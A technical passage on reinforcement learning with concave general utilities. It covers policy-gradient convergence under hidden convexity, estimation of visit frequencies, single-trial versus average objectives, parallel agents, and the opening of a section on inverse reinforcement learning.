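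## Policy gradients and why local search can reach the global optimum

Most deep reinforcement learning systems keep a single policy with adjustable parameters θ and repeatedly make small changes to θ that they estimate will raise the objective, rather than solving a full reward problem in every round. This method, policy gradient ascent, also works for concave utilities. However, F is concave in the occupancy measure but not in θ, so gradient ascent could stop at a poor local maximum. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proved that this cannot happen in small problems that meet certain conditions.

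### The gradient of a utility

Let d_θ be the occupancy measure of the policy with parameters θ. By the chain rule,

∇_θ F(d_θ) = Σ_{s,a} [∂F/∂d(s,a)] ∇_θ d_θ(s,a).

For a fixed reward r, the return ⟨r,d_θ⟩ has the gradient Σ r(s,a) ∇_θ d_θ(s,a). The two expressions are equal if r is the gradient reward at the current policy. The policy gradient of a utility is therefore the ordinary policy gradient, with the gradient reward held fixed during differentiation. For a policy stored as a table of action probabilities, it is

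∂F/∂π(a|s) = d(s) Q(s,a),

where Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s under the gradient reward. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, the 2022 paper mentioned earlier, states this theorem for any differentiable F.

In the two-state environment with γ = 0.9, the gradient reward for state entropy at the uniform policy is −0.402 at A and −0.201 at B. The action leading to B is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.201 = 0.181 more than the other. Multiplying by d(A) = 0.55 and d(B) = 0.45 gives slopes of 0.099 in p and 0.081 in q. If the agent changes p and q by half their slopes and recomputes the reward after each step, three steps take d(B) from 0.45 to 0.491, 0.498 and 0.4996. Mirror descent took almost the same path in the previous section.

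An agent can estimate the gradient from sampled episodes, and a step along that estimate makes each action more likely in proportion to the rewards that followed it. The environment supplies those rewards in an ordinary problem, but with a nonlinear utility the agent has to compute them from visit frequencies that it does not know.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid estimating those frequencies, because estimates of distributions over large spaces converge slowly. Write J(θ,r) for the return ⟨r,d_θ⟩ and f for −F. Their theorem is that

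∇_θ F(d_θ) = lim_{δ→0} argmax_x min_r { J(θ,r) + δ⟨∇_θ J(θ,r), x⟩ + f∗(−r) − (δ/2)‖x‖² },

where x has one entry per parameter. The first two terms approximate the return under r after the parameters move by δx. By the conjugate formula from the first section, minimising over r turns them into the utility after that move. To first order, this leaves F(d_θ) + δ⟨∇_θ F, x⟩ − (δ/2)‖x‖², which is largest when x is the gradient.

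The formula needs only returns and ordinary policy gradients under trial rewards, both of which the agent can estimate from episodes. With n episodes, the expected squared error is at most of order

C²(G² + L²M²)/(n(1 − γ)⁴) + C²L²/(n(1 − γ)⁶),

plus a small term for cutting episodes short. Here G bounds the gradient reward, L bounds how fast it changes with d, M bounds the slope of the conjugate, and C bounds how sensitive the policy is to its parameters. The error itself therefore shrinks as 1/√n. For a linear utility L = 0, so only the G² term remains.

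This route estimates the return under r as ⟨r,d̂⟩, where d̂ contains the sampled visit frequencies. As δ goes to 0, the minimising reward becomes ∇F(d̂), which an agent could also compute by counting visits in the same episodes.

Zhang and colleagues tested the estimator on Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes that end the episode. Its estimates pointed in nearly the same direction as the true gradient for every utility they tried, and a policy trained by gradient ascent on state entropy covered the grid much better than random actions did.

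### A short step towards the optimum

The proof that local search succeeds uses hidden convexity, the property that the problem becomes concave when rewritten in terms of d. Let d be the current occupancy measure and d\* an optimal one. For any α between 0 and 1, the point d_α = (1 − α)d + αd\* lies in the occupancy polytope K, and concavity gives

F(d_α) ≥ F(d) + α[F(d\*) − F(d)].

Now map d_α back to policy parameters θ_α. If this inverse map stretches distances by at most a factor ℓ, then

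‖θ_α − θ‖ ≤ αℓ‖d\* − d‖.

Moving a distance proportional to α therefore increases the objective by at least an amount proportional to α. If d is not optimal, the slope in that direction is positive, so every stationary point is a global optimum.

The same step gives a convergence rate. Suppose the gradient with respect to θ changes by at most L times the change in θ, and the agent uses the step size 1/L. One gradient step then does at least as well as moving to θ_α, apart from a loss of at most Lα²ℓ²‖d\* − d‖². If D is the largest distance between two occupancy measures, the shortfall g_k after k steps satisfies

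g_{k+1} ≤ (1 − α)g_k + α²Lℓ²D².

The Frank–Wolfe method had a recursion of the same form, with a step size that the algorithm had to choose. Here α appears only in the proof, so we can pick the best value for every step, which gives

g_k ≤ 4Lℓ²D²/(k + 1).

Strong concavity makes convergence geometric. Suppose F(d_α) exceeds the weighted average of F(d) and F(d\*) by at least μα(1 − α)‖d\* − d‖² for some μ > 0. With α = μ/(μ + Lℓ²), this extra gain cancels the loss term, so each step multiplies the shortfall by at most 1 − α.

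For tabular policies, Zhang and colleagues replaced ℓ and D with explicit quantities. Their bound is 20L|S|/((1 − γ)²(k + 1)), multiplied by the square of the largest ratio between an optimal policy's visits to a state and that state's starting probability. For ordinary rewards, this improved the bound on the number of updates that plain policy gradient ascent needs from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε. Agarwal and colleagues had proved the earlier bound in 2019.

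### What the proof assumes

The convergence rates require exact gradients, a concave F, a gradient that changes at a bounded rate, and a one-to-one correspondence between parameters and occupancy measures. The sets of parameters and occupancy measures must both be closed and convex, and the inverse map must not stretch distances by more than a fixed factor.

Fatkhullin, He and Hu (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity*, give an example of why the last condition matters. After a change of sign, the task is to maximise x² for x between δ and 1. The objective is convex in x but linear in u = x². If δ > 0, gradient ascent reaches x = 1 from any starting point. If δ = 0, gradient ascent that starts at x = 0 never moves, because the slope there is zero, even though x = 0 is the worst point. The inverse map x = √u is infinitely steep at u = 0.

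Something similar happens in an MDP when the agent never visits a state. In the two-state environment with γ = 0.9, let the agent earn 1 for staying at B, lose 1 for leaving B, and earn nothing at A. Suppose it currently stays at A and would leave B immediately. Going to B more often would lower its return, because it would lose 1 each time it left. Changing its behaviour at B has no effect, because d(B) = 0. The agent is stuck with a return of 0, although going to B and staying there would earn 0.9.

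If one episode in ten started at B, the slope in q would be 0.011 instead of 0. The agent would slowly learn to stay at B, and once q passed 0.5, moving there from A would increase the objective. This is why Zhang and colleagues require every state to have a positive starting probability μ(s). It guarantees that d(s) ≥ (1 − γ)μ(s), so the recovery formula never divides by zero.

Softmax policies convert a list of scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score in a state leaves the policy unchanged, and a deterministic policy requires infinite scores. The theorem applies to softmax policies only after we remove that redundancy and restrict the scores to a bounded set.

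Even when all the conditions hold, the constants can be enormous. Fatkhullin and colleagues cite a function with hidden convexity and a single minimum. From a certain starting point, any descent method needs a number of steps exponential in the number of variables to reduce the function's value by 75%.

### Strong concavity and state-only objectives

Zhang and colleagues describe state entropy as "(strongly) concave", but it is strongly concave only in the state marginal. Their geometric convergence rate requires strong concavity in the state-action measure.

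At γ = 0.9, the two optimal policies from the earlier example (p = q = 0.556, and p = 1 with q = 0.111) have the same state marginal, but d(B,stay) is 0.278 for the first and 0.056 for the second. Every point on the line between their state-action measures has that same state marginal and so the same entropy, log 2. A strongly concave function would be higher in the middle, so the entropy is not strongly concave in the state-action measure. Neither is any other utility that depends only on d(s), including the KL divergence between state marginals used for imitation.

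Joint entropy meets the condition because the second derivative of −x log x is −1/x, which is at most −1 for probabilities. Policy entropy also meets it. The gap between −H_π and its tangent is an action penalty, and the bound in the section on reference policies shows that this penalty is at least (1 − γ) times the KL divergence between the occupancy measures. That divergence is at least half the square of the sum of absolute differences between the measures. But both entropies have unbounded gradient rewards, so they still need smoothing or a lower limit on the relevant probabilities.

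Learning can still be fast when the condition fails. In the state-entropy example above, each step reduced the shortfall by a factor of about 25 to 30, even though state entropy is not strongly concave and no episode starts at B. The theorem's conditions are therefore sufficient for geometric convergence but not necessary.

### Noisy gradients

Zhang and colleagues' rates assume exact gradients. Fatkhullin and colleagues extended the argument to random gradient estimates that are correct on average and have bounded variance. Their methods use one estimate per step, without large batches. The number of steps needed to get within ε of the optimum grows as 1/ε³ in general and as 1/ε under strong concavity. With momentum (averaging each new gradient with earlier ones), the guarantee applies to the last policy, so the agent need not store a mixture of policies.

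For many utilities, the estimated reward is not correct on average. If an agent estimates d from samples and puts the estimate into a nonlinear function such as log d(s), the resulting reward is biased. For the squared distance to an expert, the gradient reward is linear in d, so the bias disappears if the agent uses separate episodes to estimate the reward and the policy gradient. For entropy, some bias remains with any finite number of episodes.

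### Where neural networks break the argument

A neural network usually has far fewer parameters than there are state-action pairs, so it can produce only some of the occupancy measures in K, and these rarely form a convex set. The short step towards d\* may then lead to a measure that no setting of the parameters can produce.

This can trap an agent even with an ordinary reward. Let γ = 0.9 and let the agent earn 1 each time it stays in its current state. Suppose its network has one parameter, the probability of taking the action that leads to B, and uses it in both states. The return is 1 when the parameter is 0, 0.5 when it is 0.5, and 0.9 when it is 1. If the parameter starts near 1, local search will move it to 1 and stop there, with a return of 0.9. With a separate parameter for each state, the agent could learn to stay at A without changing what it does at B.

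Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning*, weaken the assumption of a global one-to-one correspondence, requiring one only in a neighbourhood of each parameter setting. The inverse must not stretch distances too much, and a short step towards the optimum must stay inside that neighbourhood. Tabular policies satisfy this assumption, but the one-parameter network above does not. Barakat and colleagues call the assumption strong and say relaxing it further is delicate.

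Milosevic and Scherf argue that a nonlinear utility is only a small disadvantage in deep reinforcement learning, because the algorithms used there are local anyway. They base this on actor-critic methods such as TRPO and its successor PPO, which train a policy (the actor) together with a value estimate (the critic). If the reward is the gradient reward, the expected advantage that these methods maximise is the first-order change in F. The update uses nothing else about F, so it has the same form for linear, concave and other differentiable utilities.

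Q-learning is an exception because it searches for the best response to the current gradient reward, and that policy may be far from the best one for F. Milosevic and Scherf leave convergence guarantees for their framework to future work.

The argument is convincing for the update step but does not address how hard it is to find the reward. A standard actor-critic agent observes its rewards, but an agent with a nonlinear utility has to re-estimate its visit frequencies after every policy change to compute its reward. In a large environment, this estimation may be harder than the update.

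### Estimating visits with a density model

Counting visits does not work for estimating d when most states appear at most once in the data. The usual way of learning value functions is also hard to adapt. It uses an equation that relates a state's value to the value of the next state, which the agent observes. The flow constraints on d instead relate a state to all the states that could have led to it, and the agent cannot sample those on demand.

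Barakat and colleagues instead fit a probability model with m parameters, such as a neural network that outputs a distribution over states. They fit it by maximum likelihood to states sampled from the current policy's state marginal. Multiplying the model's probability for a state by the policy's known action probabilities gives an estimate of d(s,a). The algorithm computes the gradient reward only at state-action pairs that appear in its episodes.

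If the model class contains the true distribution and varies smoothly with its parameters, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the total absolute error from n samples is at most

6 √(12 m log(2Bn/δ) / n),

where B depends on the class (rounding Bn up to a whole number). The number of samples needed for accuracy ε grows as m/ε² and does not depend directly on the number of states. The constants are large. The total error between two distributions can never exceed 2, and with m = 1,000, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound falls below 2 only after about two million samples.

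With this estimator, their policy gradient algorithm needs on the order of m/ε⁴ samples to get within ε of the best value of a concave utility, under the strong assumption about policies described above. For non-concave utilities, about m/ε² samples are enough to make the expected squared gradient smaller than ε.

The experiments combined a sparse reward with demonstrations. On a grid where several agents had to reach different goals, counting visits worked fairly well with 100 joint states, but the density model did much better than counting with 1,000 and 10,000. It also outperformed counting on a continuous navigation task, where counting required dividing the space into cells. In a StarCraft battle, counting was infeasible, so there was no baseline. Barakat and colleagues present these results as a proof of concept and do not claim state-of-the-art performance.

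### Exploration with linear features

The methods so far improve a policy using data from the states it already visits, without deliberately exploring poorly known parts of the environment. Lin and colleagues added exploration for large state spaces, under strong assumptions about how the environment works.

Their main setting is a bilinear MDP, in which

P(s'|s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀ M ψ(s').

The agent knows the feature vectors φ and ψ but not the matrix M. This structure makes visit frequencies easy to represent. In an episode of H steps, let d_h be the measure at step h and ω_h the average of φ under d_h. The probability of reaching s at step h is the sum of P(s|s',a')d_{h−1}(s',a') over all previous pairs, so

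d_h(s,a) = π_h(a|s) ω_{h−1}ᵀ M ψ(s).

The agent needs only M and one average feature vector per step to compute d_h at any pair.

Each round of the OCUPO algorithm estimates M by regression on observed transitions, then estimates ω and the resulting gradient reward. It next computes Q-values, adding a bonus for feature directions it has rarely tried. Finally, it multiplies each action's probability by exp(ηQ) and normalises, which is the same closed-form update as in TRPO's exact version.

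The on-policy version collects fresh episodes in every round and averages their features to get ω. It needs about 1/ε² rounds with about 1/ε² episodes each, so about 1/ε⁴ episodes in total.

The off-policy version runs one new episode per round and reuses all the old ones. It estimates the current policy's expected features by working backwards, because averaging features over old episodes would describe the old policies. For each step h, it starts with the expected feature vector in every state at that step under the current policy. It then uses old transitions to predict this vector from one step earlier, and repeats this until it reaches the start of the episode. The old transitions are still valid because transition probabilities do not depend on the policy. Reusing old data gives the 1/ε² rate mentioned earlier.

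When the algorithm reuses data, its policies depend on the same data as the estimates, so the estimates must be accurate for every policy it might produce. To keep the set of possible policies manageable, the algorithm projects each new policy onto a fixed class, such as softmax policies with scores that are linear in known features. The result is within about ε plus a projection error of the optimum, and collecting more episodes does not remove the projection error.

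Lin and colleagues also treat linear MDPs, where the agent knows φ but not ψ, so each possible next state has its own unknown coefficients. The algorithm stores coefficients only for next states it has observed and uses zero for the rest. The dependence on ε stays at 1/ε², but the dependence on the number of features is worse.

All three guarantees apply to a mixture of the policies from every round. The proof bounds the shortfall of each policy by ⟨∇F(d_k), d\* − d_k⟩ and then treats the problem as ordinary learning with changing rewards. It never maps a short step in K back to parameters, so the starting distribution need not cover every state.

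The utility is a sum of concave functions f_h(d_h), one per step, and each f_h must have a bounded gradient that changes at a bounded rate. Each entry of the gradient must also depend only on the visits to its own state-action pair, or to a small known group of pairs. Smoothed joint entropy and the squared distance to an expert meet these conditions, as does smoothed state entropy when there are few actions. A penalty on total expected cost generally does not, because its gradient depends on visits to every pair with a cost.

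Summing over steps also changes what entropy measures. An agent that cycles through all the states in a fixed order has zero state entropy at every step, although its time-averaged state distribution is uniform.

### The grid experiments

Lin and colleagues tested the algorithms on an 11×11 grid with four rooms and on an empty 9×9 grid, with 40-step episodes and five random seeds. The tasks included maximising state entropy at every step, spreading final positions evenly across three corners, and matching a heart-shaped distribution of final positions.

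In the first comparison, the on-policy and off-policy versions each made 1,000 updates, and both learned the intended patterns. The on-policy version generally improved faster per update, but it used 2 million episodes, while the off-policy version used only 1,000.

When each method had 50,000 episodes, the off-policy version had the lowest average regret on both tasks, state entropy and the three corners. The on-policy version ran with batches of 10 to 5,000 episodes. This suggests that reusing data helps, but the off-policy version also made 50,000 updates, while the on-policy version made at most 5,000. Lin and colleagues also did not tune the settings separately for each batch size.

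The experiments did not test whether the method can handle very large state spaces, which is the main promise of the theory. The features came from the true transition matrix, and the full four-room grid had 104 features for 104 reachable cells. Further tests with 16 to 64 features also worked, but on the same small grid. The experiments did not compare the method with others for concave utilities.

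The theory also does little to explain why so few episodes were enough. For entropy, the bound on how fast the gradient changes is 1/τ, where τ is the smoothing constant. The number of episodes required by the off-policy guarantee grows with the square of 1/τ. The experiments used τ = 10⁻⁸, so the guarantee requires at least 10¹⁶ episodes at ε = 1.

### Utilities chosen after training

All these algorithms start learning again when the utility changes. Bagatella and colleagues avoid this by training a family of soft-optimal policies on a fixed dataset, then searching that family once someone specifies a utility, as described in the section on entropies.

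The method builds on forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021. Each policy π_z in the family has a matrix of discounted visits from every state-action pair to every other, which the method approximates by a product F_zᵀB of two smaller matrices. Here F_z is the "forward" matrix, not the utility. The Q-values for a reward vector r are then F_zᵀ(Br), so the method uses the reward only through the short vector Br. Training makes π_z optimal for the reward r with Br = z.

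The original method may return only deterministic policies. In an environment with one state and two actions, it can miss the uniform policy, which has the highest entropy. Bagatella and colleagues add policy entropy during training and rescale z to have length below 1. The policy is uniform at length 0 and approaches a deterministic policy as the length approaches 1. Given a utility, the method tries different values of z, estimates the visits each policy would produce, and keeps the best. It needs no gradient of the utility and returns a single policy.

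The earlier theorem, that such a family contains a nearly optimal policy for every differentiable utility, requires an exact factorisation. In a finite environment, the full matrix of visits is invertible, so factorising it exactly requires z to have as many entries as there are state-action pairs. If z is short enough to search, it can only approximate the matrix, and the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

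### Uncertain utilities

A designer may also be unsure which utility is the right one. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* describes the possibilities by a parameter ξ and, in the sign convention used here, seeks

max over θ of min over ξ of F_ξ(d_θ).

This is reward-robust learning when ξ is an unknown reward, and constrained reinforcement learning when ξ lists the penalties for breaking a set of cost limits. The basic algorithm alternates between several steps that make ξ worse for the agent and one step that improves the policy. The bound on its distance from stationarity shrinks as 1/√K over K rounds.

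This rate requires F_ξ to be strongly convex in ξ. Neither special case meets this condition, because both are linear in ξ, but adding a small quadratic term in ξ would fix this. A second algorithm handles utilities that don't meet the condition by adding quadratic terms that keep both θ and ξ near reference points. Such utilities arise, for example, when the features that define good exploration drift after training.

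Hidden convexity strengthens the first result. If every F_ξ is concave in d, their minimum over ξ is also concave in d. Therefore, for tabular policies with a starting distribution that covers every state, an exact stationary point of the robust problem is a global optimum.

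## Average behaviour and single trajectories

The objective F(d) scores average behaviour over infinitely many episodes, but a robot with one battery charge may get only one chance to search a building. Suppose that at the start of each run in the two-state environment, with γ = 0.9, the robot either stays at A for ever, with probability 0.444, or goes to B and stays there. On average it divides its discounted time evenly between the states, so its state entropy is the maximum, 0.693, but in every run it spends at least 90% of that time in one state.

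### The finite-trial objective

To score a single run, replace the probabilities in d with what the agent actually did:

d̂(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t 1[s_t = s and a_t = a],

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For n independent runs, let d̂_n be the average of their tables. The finite-trial objective, which Mutti and colleagues proposed in 2022 for episodes of fixed length, is

F_n(π) = E[F(d̂_n)].

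The expected value of d̂_n is d. The tangent inequality for concave functions therefore gives

F(d̂_n) ≤ F(d) + ⟨∇F(d), d̂_n − d⟩.

Averaging over runs makes the last term vanish, which leaves Jensen's inequality, F_n(π) ≤ F(d). The two sides are equal if F is linear, so ordinary reward maximisation has no gap. A limit on expected cost leaves no gap either, but requiring the agent to stay within its budget on every run is a different problem.

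The table compares six behaviours in the example by their state entropy. As before, p is the chance of switching at A and q is the chance of staying at B.

| Behaviour | F(d) | Expected F on one run |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between A and B | 0.693 | 0.181 |
| p = 0.111, q = 1 | 0.693 | 0.532 |
| p = q = 0.556 | 0.693 | 0.672 |
| Switch at every step | 0.692 | 0.692 |
| p = 1, q = 0.111 | 0.693 | 0.692 |
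| Planned schedule | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The second row is the stationary policy that the recovery formula produces from the coin toss. It has the same occupancy measure as the coin toss but a very different score on a single run. Switching at every step is slightly suboptimal on average, but every run is the same, so its score on a single run is no lower than its score on average.

### How fast the gap closes

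With more runs, the coin toss improves. Its expected entropy is 0.440 for two runs, 0.651 for ten and 0.689 for a hundred, so the shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/n. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, proved that it cannot shrink faster when F is strongly concave. If F lies below its tangents by at least c/2 times the squared distance, then

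F(d) − F_n(π) ≥ (c/2n) Σ Var[d̂(s,a)],

where the variances are those of a single run. The proof subtracts that squared distance from the right side of the tangent inequality and takes the average. For the squared distance to an expert, the two sides are equal.

Mutti and colleagues bounded the loss from optimising F(d) when the agent will have only n runs. Suppose that F changes by at most L times the total absolute change in the state distribution. With S states and episodes of T steps, the loss is at most

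4LT √(2S log(4T/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound is very loose. With L = 1, three states, six steps and δ = 0.05, it falls below 2, the largest loss possible, only after about 5,300 episodes. Combining Jensen's inequality with a bound on the variance gives L√(S/n), which is 1.73 for a single episode. Neither bound shows that a loss actually occurs in a given problem, which takes examples like the one above.

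### Why memory helps

The planned schedule in the table sends the agent to B whenever that step's weight fits in what remains of B's half of the total. The agent is at B on steps 1 to 7, then on steps 12 and 37, and so on. Because the later weights always add up to more than the current one, B's share converges to 0.5. No stationary policy can guarantee this, because the deterministic ones give B a share of 0, 0.474 or 0.9, and the random ones vary from run to run.

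The schedule can depend on the time step alone because nothing in this environment is random. In a similar example from Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, an agent starts between two rooms with just enough time to explore both. If it chooses a room at random each time it is between them, it explores the same room twice on half of its runs. A human would avoid this by remembering which room was left to explore.

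A policy with a clock would also solve this, by sending the agent left at the start and right halfway through. But a draught might first push the agent into a random room. When the agent is back in the middle at the halfway point, a policy that depends only on place and time will pick the wrong room with probability one half, while an agent that remembers the first room will always pick the other one.

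Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, proved that in discounted problems, time-dependent policies can beat every stationary policy on a single run, and history-dependent policies can beat every time-dependent one. This is consistent with stationary policies being sufficient for d, because two policies with the same d can produce different distributions of whole trajectories.

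A policy that can depend on the full history never needs to randomise. *Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2023) shows this by treating every possible history as a state of a larger MDP. The reward is F(d̂) at the end of the episode and zero before that. This is an ordinary reward problem, so some deterministic policy is optimal.

They argue that memoryless policies do worse because such a policy must randomise wherever the best action depends on the past. That can be true of stationary policies, which may meet the same state many times in one run, but a policy with a clock is at a disadvantage because it lacks information about the past. It meets each combination of state and time at most once, so its expected score is linear in its action probabilities there, and a deterministic choice is always at least as good. In the draught example, going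 left at half-time does exactly as well as tossing a coin.

### Why planning for one run is hard

The larger MDP has more than S^T states, so solving it directly is feasible only for tiny problems. Mutti and colleagues concluded in 2022 that finding the best history-dependent policy is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it in general unless P = NP. However, the reduction in the 2023 version of the proof seems to go in the wrong direction. It shows how to solve the single-run problem with a solver for partially observed MDPs, which are known to be hard. A hardness proof has to show that a solver for the single-run problem could solve a problem already known to be hard.

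The result holds, because Santos and colleagues give a simpler proof based on the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a target k. The agent moves along a chain of states, one per number, and at each state either includes the number or leaves it out. The utility is minus the squared difference between the sum of the included numbers and k. This utility is concave in d and equals zero exactly when the included numbers add up to k.

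For instance, suppose the numbers are 3 and 5 and the target is 4. An agent that includes each number with probability 1/2 has an average sum of 4, so F(d) is 0, the maximum. On a single run the sum can only be 0, 3, 5 or 8, so the best possible score is −1. Optimising the average is easy because the probability of including each number can be a fraction.

The amount of data needed is less of an obstacle. Mutti and colleagues show that if the agent had a perfect planner and knew the utility, its total regret over K episodes would grow at most as T²S√(AK), up to logarithmic factors, where A is the number of actions. The regret of an optimal algorithm for ordinary rewards depends on K and A in the same way.

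### Tests on single runs

Mutti and colleagues compared the best policy for a single run with the best policy for F(d) in three very small environments, using 1,000 runs of each.

- Exploration: over 6 steps in a three-state environment, the single-run policy always visited the states equally often, for the maximum entropy of log 3, or 1.099. The other policy sometimes missed this.
- Imitation: over 12 steps, the single-run policy exactly matched an expert who spends one third of the time in one state and two thirds in another, so its KL divergence was always 0. The other policy's was sometimes positive.
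- Investment: over 5 steps, an agent chose between safe and risky assets, with the tail risk measure CVaR at level 0.4 as the utility. The single-run policy reacted to its luck so far and did significantly better.

The investment example supports the case for memory but not the Jensen argument, because tail risk per step is convex in d.

For larger problems, Santos and colleagues replace the full history with a running table of discounted visits. Each step adds γ^t to the entry for the current state-action pair, and F is evaluated on the table at the end. Stopping after H steps introduces an error of at most 8Lγ^H, or about 0.0002L for γ = 0.9 and H = 100. The table is easy to update but does not reduce the number of possible situations.

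The agent runs Monte Carlo tree search at every step, so it plans only for situations it reaches. The search simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. It finds the optimal action if it runs for long enough, but the hardness result implies that this may take impractically long.

The experiments compare the method with a random policy and the policy that is best for F(d), using 10 runs per setting and 4,000 search iterations per step. The table shows average costs, so lower is better. The last task has several cost functions, and the agent's score is the worst of them. Its small example has the same dynamics as the entropy example, and only the objective differs.

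| Task and environment | Random | Best for F(d) | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, small example | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Entropy, FrozenLake | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Entropy, Taxi | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Entropy, MountainCar | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Imitation, small example | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Imitation, FrozenLake | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Imitation, Taxi | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Imitation, MountainCar | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
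| Worst of several costs, small example | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.07 |

In the three larger entropy tasks, the best policy for F(d) barely improved on random behaviour, and tree search added a further gain at least twice as large. However, tree search differs from that policy in both its objective and its memory, so the experiment does not show how much each contributes. Training a stationary policy on the single-run objective would have helped to separate the two effects. Tree search also requires a simulator, and its table of visits becomes unwieldy with many states and actions.

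### Discounted and long-run frequencies

In 2022, Mutti and colleagues suggested that the gap between a single run and average behaviour fades in infinite-horizon problems. Santos and colleagues found that this depends on how one measures visits.

With discounting, the gap remains however long the run is, because the early steps carry most of the weight and chance affects them. A discount factor closer to 1 can reduce the gap. For a policy that moves to B with the same probability from both states, with that probability set so that d(B) = 0.5, the gap is 0.021 at γ = 0.9 and 0.0025 at γ = 0.99.

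Visitation can also mean the long-run fraction of time spent in each state, without discounting. An environment is unichain if, under every deterministic stationary policy, the agent ends up in the same set of recurring states wherever it starts. In such an environment, the visit frequencies of a single endless run under a stationary policy converge to their average with probability 1. For any continuous, bounded F, there is then no gap between the expected value of F on a single run and the value of F at the average frequencies.

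The gap can persist even in an endless run if the agent can get trapped in one of several separate sets of states. For example, an agent that randomly enters one of two rooms and can never leave will see only that room. When Santos and colleagues added a little noise to three small environments, so that every state could lead to every other, the gap disappeared as γ approached 1 but remained for smaller γ.

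The zero-gap result covers only stationary policies. If an agent draws a policy from a list and follows it forever, its long-run frequencies depend on the draw, even in a unichain environment. The algorithms that output mixtures therefore still have a gap. Converting the mixture into its stationary equivalent closes the gap in a unichain environment, but with discounting it may only narrow the gap, as in the first two rows of the entropy table.

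### Several agents in parallel

When the number of runs is finite but greater than one, it matters whether the runs can share information. Mutti and colleagues point out that n runs in sequence are equivalent to one long run if the agent remembers the earlier ones. Parallel copies that communicate are equivalent to a single agent with a much larger state. In both cases a deterministic policy is still sufficient.

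Parallel copies that cannot communicate all visit the same states if they follow the same deterministic policy in a deterministic environment. Randomising at a fork is then useful because it sends some copies down each branch.

Another solution is to give each copy its own policy. De Paola, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diversity In Parallel Agents*, train m agents in separate copies of an environment to maximise the entropy of their pooled data. If agent i has state marginal d_i and the average of these is d̄, then

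H(d̄) = (1/m) Σ_i H(d_i) + (1/m) Σ_i KL(d_i‖d̄).

The first term is the average of the agents' entropies. The second measures how much the agents differ, and it equals DIAYN's mutual information when skills are equally likely. The second term is convex, but the sum is concave because it is the entropy of the average marginal.

In the two-state environment, if one agent stays at A and the other goes to B and stays there, their average entropy is 0.163 and their diversity is 0.526, so their pooled entropy is 0.688 in every run. Two agents that independently toss the weighted coin have a pooled entropy of only 0.440 on average.

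The finite-trial objective also makes the gradient easier to estimate. For entropy, estimating the gradient of F(d) from samples gives a biased result, but here the target is the entropy of the sample itself. Each agent can therefore multiply the usual policy gradient term by the pooled entropy the team observed to get an unbiased estimate.

De Paola and colleagues tested the method on 43-state grids, some with two rooms and some with a maze, using teams of two, four or six agents. The teams reached higher entropy and visited more distinct states than a single policy trained on the same number of trajectories. The researchers then trained Q-learning on the collected data, with each state in turn as the goal. Q-learning reached far more of the goals with data from the specialised agents than with data from a single policy or from random behaviour.

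The theory behind the method is weaker. It bounds how many samples are needed for the data's entropy to come close to that of the distribution that produced them. The bound is lower for specialists because each covers a smaller region. For a uniform distribution over 43 states, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 1.7 billion samples. It also assumes independent samples, whereas successive states in a trajectory depend on each other.

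### When the average is the right target

If the goal is to collect a dataset over many episodes, only the pooled data matter. A run that covers one room is useful as long as other runs cover the rest, and with enough runs F(d̂_n) is close to F(d). The same applies to training an exploration policy that will later gather data for many tasks.

Averaging also applies to large populations in which each member acts only once. In the electric car example, d describes the behaviour of the whole fleet, and no individual car has to follow the charging target. By contrast, Mutti and colleagues cite trading, driving and medical treatment as cases where a single run matters, because good results for other patients do not help a patient who has a bad one.

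For imitation, the choice depends on how the demonstrators behave. Suppose 44.4% of them stay at A and the rest go to B and stay there. The coin-toss policy behaves like one of the demonstrators on every run and matches their average exactly. But if each run is scored by minus the squared distance to their state marginal, the coin-toss policy's expected score is −0.40, while the planned schedule scores 0 by dividing its time in a way no demonstrator does. Both policies maximise F(d). To reproduce the mix of individual behaviours reliably, a learner would have to match the distribution of whole trajectories.

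Policy entropy is meaningful only as an average over runs. In a large environment, a single run visits most states at most once, and one observed action has zero empirical entropy whatever the policy was.

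## Inferring an objective from observed behaviour

So far, the utility has been known and the task has been to find the behaviour that maximises it. Often, though, an observer sees an agent's behaviour without knowing its objective, and researchers originally developed inverse reinforcement learning to infer that objective. The usual argument for the method is that a reward describes a task independently of the environment, so a reward learned from one driver in one city could train a different car in another. The argument is weaker for agents that maximise a concave utility, because the reward that explains their behaviour can change with the environment.

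### Rewards as dual variables

Suppose an expert maximises ⟨r,d⟩ + λH_π(d), where the observer knows the temperature λ but not the reward r. As *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* explains, inverse reinforcement learning without a cost regulariser returns the dual variables (prices) of the constraints d(s,a) = d_E(s,a). The soft Bellman equation shows which prices are possible. The optimal policy satisfies λ log π_E(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), and writing out Q gives

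r(s,a) = λ log π_E(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a)V(s').

Every choice of V gives a reward that fits the expert perfectly, so *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) describes the reward as determined only up to an arbitrary value function. The terms in V are called potential shaping. The flow constraints fix their expected value at (1 − γ) Σ_s μ(s)V(s) under every policy, so these terms never change which policy is best.

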